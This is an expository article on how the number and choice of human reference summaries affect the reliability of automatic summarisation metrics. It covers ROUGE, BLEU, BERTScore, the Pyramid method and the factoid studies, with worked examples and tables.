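# How the number of reference summaries limits the reliability of summary evaluation

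## What a reference-based score measures and what makes it reliable

Automatic summarisation is the task of shortening a text by computer while keeping its most important information. Researchers most often evaluate a summarisation program by using a formula to measure how similar its output is to a summary of the same text written by a person. The person's summary is called the *reference* or "gold reference". Older papers call it the "model summary", which is misleading now that "model" usually means the program. The summary being tested is the *candidate*. A *system* is any program that writes candidates, from a rule that copies the first three sentences of a news story to a large language model. A system's score on a test set is normally its average score over all the documents in the set.

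Reference-based scores are attractive because they save human labour. Lin's *ROUGE* (2004), which introduced the formulas most researchers still use, estimated that even a simple round of human judging in a large shared evaluation would take more than 3,000 hours. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) found ROUGE in 79% of the recent summarisation papers they surveyed from three language-technology conferences. Researchers who use these scores assume that a candidate summary is better the more it resembles one written by a person. But people write quite different summaries of the same text, so the score depends on whose summary is used as the reference.

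### Counting shared words

ROUGE is a family of metrics that score a candidate summary by the words or word sequences it shares with a reference. ROUGE-N counts shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, so ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. Dividing that count by the number of n-grams in the reference gives *recall*, the share of the reference that the candidate covers. Dividing it by the number of n-grams in the candidate gives *precision*. *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are. Lin originally defined ROUGE-N as recall alone. That works when every summary has the same length limit, but without one a system can raise its recall by writing more, and papers on later test sets, such as *Get To The Point* (2017), report F1.

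Take an invented news story about a bridge. A system produces this candidate, eight words long:

> the council closed the old bridge for repairs

One person's reference, nine words long, reads:

> the city council closed the bridge for urgent repairs

Seven words match: "the" (twice), "council", "closed", "bridge", "for" and "repairs". Recall is 7/9, or 0.78, precision is 7/8, or 0.88, and F1 comes to 0.82. Now suppose a second person had written the reference instead:

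> officials shut the crumbling bridge until engineers can fix it

This is just as good a summary of the story, but it shares only "the" and "bridge" with the candidate. Recall drops to 2/10, precision to 2/8, and F1 to 0.22, even though the candidate is the same. ROUGE-2 falls from 0.40 to zero because the candidate and the second reference share no pair of neighbouring words.

A rival system makes the trouble plainer. Its candidate is "officials shut the bridge so engineers can fix it", and the ROUGE-1 F1 scores are then:

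| Candidate | First reference | Second reference |
|---|---|---|
| the council closed the old bridge for repairs | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| officials shut the bridge so engineers can fix it | 0.22 | 0.84 |

The wording of the reference can decide which system wins, even on real test sets. One reference for a CNN story about people-smuggling reads "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". *Get To The Point* gives "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" as a valid alternative, which has a ROUGE score of 0 against that reference.

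ROUGE-L replaces n-grams of a fixed length with the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference for recall and by the length of the candidate for precision. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one word pair with it, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 gives them equal scores although they mean opposite things. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5. For summaries of several sentences, ROUGE-L compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and pools the words they share in order. ROUGE-L does not help in the bridge example, where the shared words are already in the same order and the first candidate gets the same 0.82 and 0.22 as with ROUGE-1.

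### Comparing meaning

A metric that treated "closed" and "shut" as similar would narrow the gap between summaries that differ only in which word they use. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars" and two older word-matching metrics score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". The paper's metric, also called BERTScore, uses a language model to turn each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. For recall, it pairs each piece of the reference with the most similar piece of the candidate and averages the similarities. For precision, it does the same for each piece of the candidate, and it then combines recall and precision into F1.

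BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) feeds the reference and the candidate together into a language model, which predicts the rating a person would give the candidate. They trained the model first on millions of artificial sentence pairs, made by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and then on at least a few thousand human ratings.

The evidence for both metrics comes mainly from machine translation, where the source sentence fixes what the output has to convey. A summary writer also chooses what to include. A third person might have used the one sentence about the bridge to describe the detours that drivers now face, and a comparison of meanings would correctly find that this reference and the first candidate convey different things. So meaning-based metrics can remove much of the dependence on the reference's wording, but their scores still depend on its content. Their scales also differ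 from ROUGE's. BERTScore values tend to fall in a high, narrow band, and Casola and colleagues warn that ten points of BERTScore may represent a much larger improvement than ten points of ROUGE-1.

### Reliability and validity

Educational testing has long distinguished the reliability of a score from its validity. *Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement would come out the same if repeated under equally fair conditions, which for a reference-based score means with another fair choice of references. *Validity* is the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure, which here means how well the score follows human judgement of the summaries. A metric that returned the candidate summary's word count would be perfectly reliable, because it would ignore the references, but nearly worthless as a measure of quality.

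Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, carry the formal version over to language systems. A system's observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E that fluctuates around zero. The reliability coefficient is the share of the variation between systems' scores that comes from real differences:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(X)} = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(E)}$$

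Here Var stands for variance, and the two fractions are equal because the theory assumes that the error is independent of the true score. The coefficient ranges from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). One of their checks is to score the same outputs twice, which ROUGE passes trivially because the same candidate and reference always give the same score. They take the test set and its references as given, though they note that both can introduce error. Swapping the references in the bridge example introduces this kind of error, which rerunning ROUGE cannot reveal.

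References introduce two kinds of error. *Random reference error*, which reduces reliability, depends on whose summaries the test set happens to contain. One reference may emphasise a detail that system A included, while the next favours system B, and over many documents these differences tend to cancel. *Systematic reference bias*, which reduces validity, comes from habits that all the references share. If every reference in a test set is a clipped list of highlights, a system that writes flowing paragraphs scores slightly lower on every document, and adding similar documents only makes the biased result more precise. This bias can go unnoticed because swapping one reference for another with the same habits changes the scores very little.

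Xiao and colleagues restate an old result that connects the two properties. The correlation between two measurements cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a metric has a reliability of 0.64 and the human ratings have a reliability of 0.81, their correlation can be at most √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72, however well the metric suits the task. A metric's low correlation with human ratings may therefore be partly due to noise in the references or in the ratings.

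### Correlation, and the level at which to take it

Correlation coefficients do double duty in this field: they compare a metric with human ratings to test validity, and they compare two rankings of the same systems to test reliability. Three are in common use, and all run from −1 (complete reversal) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (complete agreement). Suppose people have rated four systems, and ROUGE has scored them too:

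| System | Human rating | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 40 |
| B | 3.5 | 41 |
| C | 3.0 | 35 |
| D | 2.0 | 30 |

*Pearson's* coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and here it is 0.94. *Spearman's* is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks instead of scores, which gives 0.80. *Kendall's* is the number of pairs of systems that the two columns order alike, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. The columns disagree only on the order of A and B, so the result is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Two papers could therefore report 0.94 and 0.67 for the same data. Pearson's value also depends heavily on D, the one clearly weak system, and falls to 0.78 without it.

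Casola and colleagues use Kendall's coefficient to measure *rank stability*, or how similar two rankings of the same systems are when only the references differ. They draw references at random for each document, rank the systems, repeat this a hundred times and correlate each pair of rankings.

It also matters what exactly one correlates. Let x_ij be the metric's score, and z_ij the human score, for system i's summary of document j, with n documents in all. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, define two levels:

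$$r_{\text{system}} = \text{Corr}_i\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_{ij},\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_j z_{ij}\right) \qquad r_{\text{summary}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \text{Corr}_i\left(x_{ij},\ z_{ij}\right)$$

The *system-level* correlation is computed by averaging each system's scores over all documents, then correlating the metric's averages with the human averages. The *summary-level* correlation is computed by correlating metric and human scores for the summaries of each document, then averaging those correlations over documents. One unlucky choice of reference can greatly reduce the correlation for its document while barely changing the system-level correlation, so a metric may be usable for ranking systems but unreliable for judging individual summaries. Papers use different names for these correlations. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) calls the average of per-document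 correlations "sample-level" and uses "summary-level" for a single correlation over all summaries pooled together. Casola and colleagues use "instance-level" for scores of individual summaries.

### From DUC and TAC to single-reference benchmarks

Most of the early evidence comes from two shared evaluations, in which many teams ran their systems on the same documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held the Document Understanding Conference (DUC) from 2001 to 2007, and in 2008 DUC became the summarisation track of the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), according to NIST's *Document Understanding Conferences* page. NIST's assessors wrote the references. Lin's *Looking for a Few Good Metrics* (2004) reports that each document or set of documents had three references in 2001, two in 2002, and four in 2003 and 2004. The main task of 2007 had 45 topics with 25 news articles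 each, according to NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures*. For each topic, four assessors each wrote a summary of about 250 words, and NIST cut off system summaries at 250 words before scoring them.

These evaluations also supplied human scores for testing the metrics. Dang and Owczarzak's *Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task* reports a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.946 between ROUGE-2 and the Pyramid score, a human count of the content that a candidate shares with the references. The 33 teams' systems had average Pyramid scores from 0.055 to 0.331, and this wide range inflated the correlation, as system D did in the table above. Among the eight people who wrote the references, the same correlation was 0.276. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) kept only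 pairs of systems whose automatic scores were as close as they commonly are in practice, and their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgement fell to near 0. The human scores had a weakness too, because in the DUC data on which Lin first tested ROUGE, the judges compared each candidate with just one reference even where several existed.

Later benchmarks are far larger, partly because neural systems need a lot of training data, and were built by collecting text that already existed online. *The State and Fate of Summarization Datasets* (Dahan and Stanovsky, 2024) surveys 133 datasets and finds that those with purpose-written human summaries are on average more than ten times smaller than the automatically collected ones. CNN/DailyMail, perhaps the most popular, has 11,490 news articles in its test set, each paired with the highlights published alongside it. XSum, described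 in *What is this Article about?* (2019), has 11,334 BBC articles in its test set, each with a one-sentence summary. Both datasets have one reference per article, whereas the main task of DUC 2007 had 45 topics with four references each, 180 in total.

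## How far people's summaries of one text differ

The three references in the bridge example differed both in wording and in what their writers selected. Harman and Over, in *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation* (2004), print two pairs of references that show how much the selection can vary. For DUC 2001, NIST had asked several people to summarise the same sets of about ten news articles in 50 words. For a set about the Exxon Valdez oil spill, both writers reported the spill in Prince William Sound in March 1989, the clean-up and the cost to Exxon, though one put the spill at 8.4 million gallons and the other at 11.3 million. For a set about crashes of US military aircraft, the two summaries shared almost no information beyond their subject. One writer made only general remarks, for instance that crashes happen more often than people might suspect, while the other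 listed the number of aircraft that had crashed, by type and year.

People also word similar content differently. Passonneau, McKeown and colleagues analyse the DUC 2006 reference summaries in *Applying the Pyramid Method in the 2006 Document Understanding Conference*. In those summaries, one person described the Concorde as "making the transatlantic flight in three and one half hrs" and another wrote that it "took less than 4 hrs to cross the Atlantic". The only words these two phrases share are "the" and "hrs".

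Harman and Over measured the word overlap between pairs of summaries of the same text by dividing the number of distinct words found in both summaries by the number found in either. The average was 0.15 for 50-word summaries and 0.20 for 200-word ones. For two summaries of equal length, 0.20 means that about a third of the distinct words in each also appear in the other. Only 6 of the 20 pairs of 50-word summaries shared any three-word sequence.

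Harman and Over also asked one person per set to judge how much of each reference the systems' summaries covered. These judgements differed no more between references that shared few words than between references that shared many. Harman and Over suspect that the judges could recognise the same content in different words, so the remaining differences came from the content itself.

### Early measurements of agreement

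Rath, Resnick and Savage (1961), in *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences*, had people pick sentences from an article instead of writing their own, so their summaries could not differ in wording alone. People's choices varied less than chance would produce, but considerably more than those of the word-frequency programs in the same experiment. Passonneau and Nenkova (2003), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries*, give figures for the experiment. Six people each chose 20 sentences from each of ten *Scientific American* articles, and on average all six agreed on only 1.6 of the 20, or 8%. People agreed with their own earlier choices only 55% of the time.

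The 8% is a strict measure, because one dissenter among six is enough to break the agreement and two sentences with the same message count as different. The 55% is harder to explain away, since it compares each person's choices only with their own, though choosing a near-duplicate sentence still counts as a change of mind. Resnick (1961) concluded in *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences* that an article may have many equally representative sets of sentences.

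Freely written summaries also differed in the shared evaluations. Across 542 pairs of single-article summaries from DUC 2002, the average word overlap was about 47%. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries* (Lin and Hovy, 2002) used the 2001 judgements of NIST's assessors, which compare content. Agreement between people was about 40% when they summarised one article and about 29% when they summarised a set of articles, where a writer has much more to choose from. The 2001 and 2002 percentages come from different measures, so they do not show that people agreed more in 2002.

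A recent dataset, *TR-EduVSum*, has many more writers per text, with 36 to 53 people summarising each of 82 Turkish educational videos. *TR-EduVSum* (2026) reports an average similarity in meaning of about 0.65 between two people's summaries, measured with a language model, and values from 0.49 to 0.77 for individual videos. The average is hard to interpret without a figure for unrelated summaries, but the range suggests that some videos leave writers much more freedom than others.

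Lin and Hovy concluded that an evaluation needs more than one reference but said they could not estimate how many. The obvious way to find out is to collect many summaries of one text and see how many are needed before the results stop changing.

### Fifty summaries of one news report

In *Examining the consensus between human summaries* (2003), Van Halteren and Teufel studied 50 summaries of one text, a BBC report of about 600 words on the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. Each writer was asked to summarise it in roughly 100 words of their own. Dutch students of English and of business communication wrote 60 summaries, of which 20 were discarded for poor English or excessive length. Researchers who were native or near-native speakers of English wrote the other ten.

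To compare content instead of wording, the two researchers broke the summaries into *factoids*, small pieces of information that they defined by comparing the summaries with each other. The sentence "The police have arrested a white Dutch man" contains five: someone arrested a suspect, the police did it, and the suspect is white, Dutch and male. "Dutch" and "male" count separately only because at least one summary mentioned one without the other. Otherwise, splitting them would not help to tell any summaries apart. Both researchers independently marked the factoids in every summary. Compared with the version they finally agreed on, an individual annotator had a recall of about 96% and a precision of about 97%, so marking errors can explain little of the variation described below.

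The 50 summaries contained 256 different factoids, while a single summary contained between 32 and 55. All 50 writers agreed on only three factoids. Van Halteren and Teufel then lowered the bar in steps, and at each step wrote a consensus summary from the factoids that enough people had included:

| Share of writers who included the factoid | Factoids | Words in the consensus summary | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
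| All | 3 | 3 | "Fortuyn was murdered." |
| At least 90% | 5 | 6 | adds that he was a politician and that the killer shot him |
| At least 75% | 11 | 20 | adds his right-wing politics, the coming election, an arrest and earlier threats |
| At least 50% | 19 | 47 | adds the radio station in Hilversum, his campaign on immigration, his good prospects, the shocked reactions and the halt to campaigning |
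| At least 30% | 45 | 104 | adds the six shots, his views on Islam, his bodyguards, the chase and the unknown motive |

A consensus summary of 100 words, the length each writer had, has to include facts that as many as 70% of the writers left out. Of the 256 factoids, 211 appeared in fewer than 30% of the summaries, and 87 did not come from the report. Some of those 87 were true facts that the writers already knew, and others were mistakes, such as the statement that the police arrested the suspect at the scene. The number of factoids kept growing as the researchers added summaries, with no sign of levelling off.

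The researchers mapped how far apart the summaries were in content to see whether the writers fell into a few groups, such as one interested in the crime and another in the election. They found only a few small clusters. They described the writers instead as roughly agreeing on which facts matter most, with agreement fading gradually as the facts become less central. A larger pool of references therefore helps, because fifty summaries show how widely people consider a fact worth including, which a single summary cannot.

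### How many references make a ranking stable

The researchers next tested how this variation affects evaluation. They had no large set of machine summaries of the report, so they treated the 50 human summaries as candidates. They ranked all 50 by F1 against one reference, counting factoids instead of words, then ranked them again with a different person's summary as the reference. The Spearman correlation between two such rankings averaged 0.20 and ranged from −0.51 to 0.85. With one reference, the order of the candidates depended mostly on who had written that reference.

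To test larger pools, they drew a random sample of N summaries, built a consensus summary from it, and ranked the 50 candidates against that consensus. They did the same with another sample of N and correlated the two rankings, repeating the procedure 1,000 times for each N. The average correlation was 0.40 with 5 summaries in each sample and 0.53 with 10. It reached 0.80 at 45 summaries, 0.90 at 95 and 0.95 at 180.

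These figures do not match the estimate for which people usually cite the paper, that a stable ranking needs 30 to 40 references. That estimate starts from the ten native and near-native writers alone. Pairs of ten-summary samples from this group gave an average correlation of 0.74, against 0.55 to 0.63 for groups of ten from the other 40. Van Halteren and Teufel judged that summaries of the better kind would bring the correlation to about 0.90 somewhere between 30 and 40. They do not show how they extrapolated, but a standard formula from educational testing gives a similar answer. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test that is m times as long as one with reliability r:

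$$r_m = \frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

With r = 0.74 for ten references, a reliability of 0.90 takes m = 3.2, or about 32 references.

A year later, Teufel and van Halteren repeated the exercise on another text in *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis* (2004). They collected 20 human summaries of a 573-word article from DUC 2002 about the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and ranked them together with 16 machine summaries from that evaluation. They also changed the scoring. The earlier scheme only considered whether a factoid was in the consensus summary, while the new *weighted factoid score* gives each factoid in a candidate summary one point for every reference that contains it.

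| | 2003, Fortuyn report | 2004, Kuwait article |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with one reference | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Average correlation with 10 references | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| References needed to reach 0.80 | 45 | 11 |
| References needed to reach 0.90 | 95 | 19 |

Teufel and van Halteren estimated that reliable evaluation needs 20 to 30 reference summaries. They found ten too few because the scores of individual summaries still varied so much between samples that the ranking was close to random.

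In the second study, they also checked whether other people could repeat the analysis, because a factoid list depends partly on judgement. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two annotators working from a given list reached a kappa of 0.86 on one text and 0.87 on the other. When each drew up their own list for the Kuwait article, kappa was 0.70. The annotators therefore agreed fairly well on what the factoids were, and better on which summaries contained them.

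Van Halteren and Teufel ranked the Fortuyn summaries by single words as well as by factoids, and the results were quite different. The reference for the word ranking was the 103 words that at least 11 people had used. The two rankings correlated at only 0.45, and one summary rose from 42nd place to 4th.

### What the factoid design can and cannot support

The number of references needed fell from 95 to 19 between the two studies, but the text and the writers also changed. The 2004 study used a weighted score and included machine output among the summaries it ranked, so these two experiments can't show how much of the improvement came from the weights. The 2004 candidates also seem to have been easier to rank. Some were especially short, and because the weighted score simply adds up points, a short summary ranks near the bottom whichever references the researchers use. Such candidates raise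 the correlation, as the clearly weak systems did at TAC 2008.

Each study used only one text, which is the most serious limitation of both. Van Halteren and Teufel wrote that studying more texts was imperative, and they suspected that some of their results depended on the kind of text. A report that covers a murder, an election and politicians' reactions gives summarizers more to choose from than, say, a weather warning.

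The 2003 result also reflects who wrote the summaries. Forty of the 50 writers were students working in a second language, and the gap between 0.74 and roughly 0.6 at ten references shows that experience matters. For trained assessors, the relevant estimate is therefore 30 to 40, not 95.

The researchers simulated pools larger than the one they had by drawing summaries with repeats, a method called the *bootstrap*. A sample of 95 references from 50 people therefore contains about 43 different people's summaries on average, and a sample of 19 from the 20 people in the 2004 study contains 12 or 13. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much results vary between samples if the people in the pool resemble summary writers in general. But it cannot simulate a new writer who mentions something nobody in the pool thought of, and the growth in factoids suggests that such writers would keep turning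 up. The number of references needed is therefore probably a little higher than the estimates.

The reference pool also included the ranked summaries, and neither paper describes keeping the two apart. A summary sampled as a reference is compared with itself and matches perfectly. When samples are small, this raises a summary's score in one ranking but not the other, which lowers the correlation. When they are large, nearly every human summary is in both samples, so its score rises in both rankings. The correlations at small N are therefore probably too low and those at large N slightly too high. This affects the 2004 study less, because its 16 machine summaries never served as references.

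### The Pyramid method

Another group, at Columbia University, had meanwhile built a scoring method on the same observation, that the number of people who mention a fact indicates its importance. They published it in 2003 and 2004, and NIST used it in its shared evaluations from 2005. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) describes how annotators find the method's content units, called *Summary Content Units*. They line up similar sentences from the different references and look for the parts that express the same meaning. In four references about the Lockerbie bombing, all four writers said that two Libyans had been accused of it, and three said that the indictment came in 1991. The accusation becomes a unit of weight 4 and the date a unit of weight 3. A unit is never longer than a clause, and annotators label it in plain words instead of a logical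 formula.

The annotators then sort the units into tiers by weight. Few facts appear in every reference and many appear in only one, so the tiers widen towards the bottom, which explains the name. Passonneau and Nenkova give a complete case with four references about the financial crisis at Philippine Airlines:

| Weight | Number of units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | the airline has a debt of more than $2 billion |
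| 3 | 6 | its pilots went on strike |
| 2 | 12 | it is Asia's oldest airline |
| 1 | 15 | it laid off 5,000 people |

To score a candidate summary, an annotator marks which of its content units are in the pyramid and adds up their weights. Suppose a candidate has ten units: one of weight 4, three of weight 3, three of weight 2, one of weight 1, and two that appear in no reference and so count as zero. Its total is 4 + 9 + 6 + 1 = 20.

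The total alone would favour long summaries, so the method divides it by the highest total that a summary with the same number of units could reach. The best ten units in this pyramid are the two of weight 4, the six of weight 3 and any two of weight 2, which add up to 8 + 18 + 4 = 30. The candidate scores 20/30, or 0.67. In general, with k references,

$$P = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} i\,D_i}{\text{Max}}, \qquad \text{Max} = \sum_{i=j+1}^{k} i\,|T_i| + j\left(X - \sum_{i=j+1}^{k} |T_i|\right)$$

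where |T_i| is the number of units in the tier of weight i, D_i is the number of those units that the candidate contains, X is the number of units in the candidate, and j is the lowest tier from which the ideal summary has to draw (here j = 2).

A text can have more than one ideal summary. In the example, an ideal summary of ten units can include any two of the twelve units of weight 2, so there are 66 such summaries. Two candidates with different content can therefore both score 1, which is impossible when the score compares them with one person's summary.

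For DUC 2005 the Columbia group added a *modified* score, which replaces X in the denominator with the average number of units in a reference. The four Philippine Airlines references have about 16 units each, and the 16 highest-weighted units add up to 42, so the same candidate scores 20/42, or 0.48. The original score resembles precision, since it measures how well a candidate used its space, while the modified score resembles recall. The modified score also takes less work, because annotators don't have to count the candidate's units that match nothing in the pyramid. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, report that it was less sensitive to annotators' errors and separated the systems better.

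### Why the Pyramid group settled on four or five

When a pyramid is built from few references, a summary's score depends partly on which references were collected, as it does with any other kind of reference. One of the Philippine Airlines summaries scored 0.76 against the other three that NIST had collected, but it averaged 0.46 against all possible pyramids of three references and scored 0.52 against nine references. NIST's three references happened to stress the facts that the summary's writer chose.

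Nenkova and Passonneau measured this effect on three sets of articles from DUC 2003, the one with the highest official scores and the two with the lowest. Each set came with four 100-word references, and they collected six more from students with strong verbal skills. For every pair of the ten summaries, they built pyramids of every size from the others and checked whether each smaller pyramid led to the same verdict as nine references. This design avoids two weaknesses of the factoid studies, because no summary was scored against itself and no reference appeared twice in a pyramid.

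With one reference, a summary's score could vary by as much as 0.5. Two summaries counted as equally good if their scores differed by less than 0.06, roughly the difference that arose when different annotators analysed the same summaries. A pyramid built from fewer than nine references could separate two summaries that were equal with nine, miss a difference that appeared with nine, or reverse the order of the two.

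| References | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed order | Any error | Rank correlation with nine references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.06 | – |

The false differences are a share of the pairs that tie under nine references, and the other two errors are shares of the pairs that don't tie. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers ranked five summaries per set against pyramids made from the other five. Reversals practically disappear at four references, and at five the remaining errors are mostly missed differences, which the researchers considered the mildest kind. They concluded that four or five references gave the best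 balance between stable scores and annotation work.

Nenkova and colleagues' estimate is far below the 20 to 30 reference summaries of the factoid studies. They explain that Teufel and van Halteren correlated complete rankings, so a swap between two nearly equal summaries counted as instability, while they themselves ignored such swaps. In their example, six systems score from 0.69 down to 0.64 against one set of references and get the same scores in reverse order against another. The rank correlation is −1, but they count this as no change because no two systems ever differ by 0.06. They add that the factoid researchers demanded a correlation above 0.95. This overstates the difference between the studies, since both factoid papers base their estimates on a correlation of about 0.90.

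The tolerance for small gaps explains only part of the difference, because the two groups also computed their correlations differently. Teufel and van Halteren compared two separate, noisy samples of references. The Pyramid group compared a small pyramid with the nine-reference ranking, which is less noisy and includes the small pyramid's own references. If the nine-reference ranking were free of error, a correlation of 0.87 with it would correspond to about 0.87², or 0.76, between two independent sets of four, because a score's correlation with the true values is the square root of its reliability. Teufel and van Halteren reported 0.76 for ten references and considered it insufficient. This rough conversion suggests that the two groups disagreed more about how much noise an evaluation can tolerate than about how noisy references are.

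The Pyramid evidence is also limited. It comes from 30 human summaries of three sets of articles, and the perfect correlation at five references rests on three rankings of five summaries each. The errors shrink as references are added partly because the standard is a pyramid of nine references, which a pyramid of eight nearly matches. The 0.06 rule is also coarse for comparing similar systems. In DUC 2006, the groups of systems that Passonneau and colleagues could tell apart had average modified scores from 0.113 to 0.241, so a gap of 0.06 covers almost half the range. Separating systems with close scores in that range takes more references or, as Harman and Over's fairly steady system rankings over dozens of article sets suggest, more documents.

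How well a pyramid separates systems also depends on factors other than the number of references. DUC 2005 used seven references per set of articles and DUC 2006 only four, yet Passonneau and colleagues found many more significant differences between systems in 2006. They attribute this partly to better systems and partly to better procedures, which included new guidelines, more practice for the annotators who built the pyramids, and a second annotator who reviewed each pyramid.

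## How scores against several references are combined

The Pyramid method weights each content unit by the number of references that contain it, so content that more writers included counts for more. Automatic metrics start by comparing the candidate summary with one reference. With k references, there are k such comparisons per document. Researchers use several rules to combine them into one score, and the choice of rule can change which of two summaries scores higher.

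### Pooled, maximum and average ROUGE

Take the bridge story again, with a third reference added to the earlier two:

1. the city council closed the bridge for urgent repairs (9 words)
2. officials shut the crumbling bridge until engineers can fix it (10 words)
3. drivers face long detours while the bridge is shut (9 words)

Candidate A is again "the council closed the old bridge for repairs". Candidate B, also eight words long, is "officials shut the bridge for repairs, causing detours". A is close only to the first person's sentence, while B shares four words with each of the three sentences.

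| Matching words | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Reference 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Candidate B | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The formula with which Lin introduced ROUGE-N *pools* the references. It adds up the matches with all of them and divides by the number of n-grams in all of them:

$$\text{ROUGE-N}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{g}\min\left(c(g),\ r_i(g)\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{g} r_i(g)}$$

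Here g runs over the different n-grams, c(g) is the count of g in the candidate, and r_i(g) is its count in reference i. Candidate A scores (7 + 2 + 2)/28, or 0.39, and candidate B scores 12/28, or 0.43. An n-gram found in several references adds several matches to the numerator, so "bridge" counts as three matches here, "shut" as two and "council" as one. Pooling therefore weights words by how many references contain them, roughly as the Pyramid method weights content units.

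The same paper then gives a different rule for several references, which is to compute ROUGE against each reference separately and keep the highest score:

$$\text{ROUGE-N}_{\text{max}} = \max_{i}\ \text{ROUGE-N}(c, r_i)$$

Now candidate A wins easily, with 7/9 against 4/9. A third rule takes the mean of the k scores:

$$\text{ROUGE-N}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{ROUGE-N}(c, r_i)$$

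| ROUGE-1 recall | Pooled | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.39 | **0.78** | 0.40 |
| Candidate B | **0.43** | 0.44 | **0.43** |

F1 ranks A and B in the same order as recall. A scores higher under the maximum (0.82 to 0.47), but B scores higher under the average (0.46 to 0.43).

Pooled recall is an average of the recalls against each reference, weighted by reference length. At DUC, the writers of one reference set worked to the same length limit, so pooling and simple averaging give nearly the same result. The results can differ more when reference lengths vary. If a candidate matches eight words of a 10-word reference and eight words of a 40-word reference, its average recall is (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.50, while its pooled recall is 16/50 = 0.32.

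The maximum favours a summary that is close to one person's, while the average and the pooled score favour one that contains what several people chose. A reasonable argument for the maximum is that every reference is a complete summary that someone considered acceptable, so a candidate should not need to resemble more than one of them. The average lowers candidate A's score for leaving out the detours, although the first two people left them out too. A reasonable argument for the average and the pooled score is that one person's choices are partly accidental, as the Fortuyn summaries showed, and under the maximum a candidate gets full credit for matching one writer's unusual selection.

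Taking the maximum score is easier to justify when references differ in wording, and taking the average is easier to justify when they differ in content. If one reference says "closed" and another says "shut", a good summary has no reason to use both words. If only some references mention the detours, the number that do is evidence of how much the detours matter. ROUGE counts matching words and doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of difference, so neither rule is clearly right for it.

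### BLEU and the meaning-based metrics

BLEU, a metric designed for machine translation, combines the references before it scores anything. It measures precision, so it asks how many of the candidate's n-grams occur in at least one reference. To stop a candidate from earning credit by repeating a word, it *clips* the count of each n-gram at the highest number of times that n-gram occurs in any single reference:

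$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g}\min\left(c(g),\ \max_i r_i(g)\right)}{\sum_{g} c(g)}$$

Precision alone would favour very short candidates, so BLEU multiplies it by a brevity penalty BP. With c now standing for the candidate's length and r for the length of the reference closest to it in length,

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N}\log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c > r\\ e^{1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r\end{cases}$$

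N is usually 4, but N = 2 is enough for the bridge example. Seven of the eight words in each candidate occur in some reference, so p₁ is 7/8 for both. Of the seven word pairs in each candidate, three of A's and four of B's occur in a reference. The closest reference length is 9, so the penalty is e^(−1/8), or 0.88. A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.62. B gains by matching "officials shut the" in the second reference and "bridge for" in the first. BLEU doesn't count how many references contain a phrase, so matching "bridge", which is in all three, adds no more to the score than matching "council", which is in one.

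An extra reference can raise BLEU's clipped counts but never lower them. It can still lower the BLEU score through the brevity penalty, which applies when the candidate is shorter than the reference closest to it in length. An eight-word candidate with one six-word reference has no penalty, but adding a nine-word reference makes 9 the closest length, so the penalty applies.

According to Casola and colleagues, BERTScore takes the highest of the scores against the individual references, as does METEOR, an older metric that also matches words by stem and synonym. BLEURT has no rule for several references, so Casola and colleagues scored each candidate against every reference and kept the highest score. BLEURT scores could also be averaged, but they can't be pooled because BLEURT has no counts to add up.

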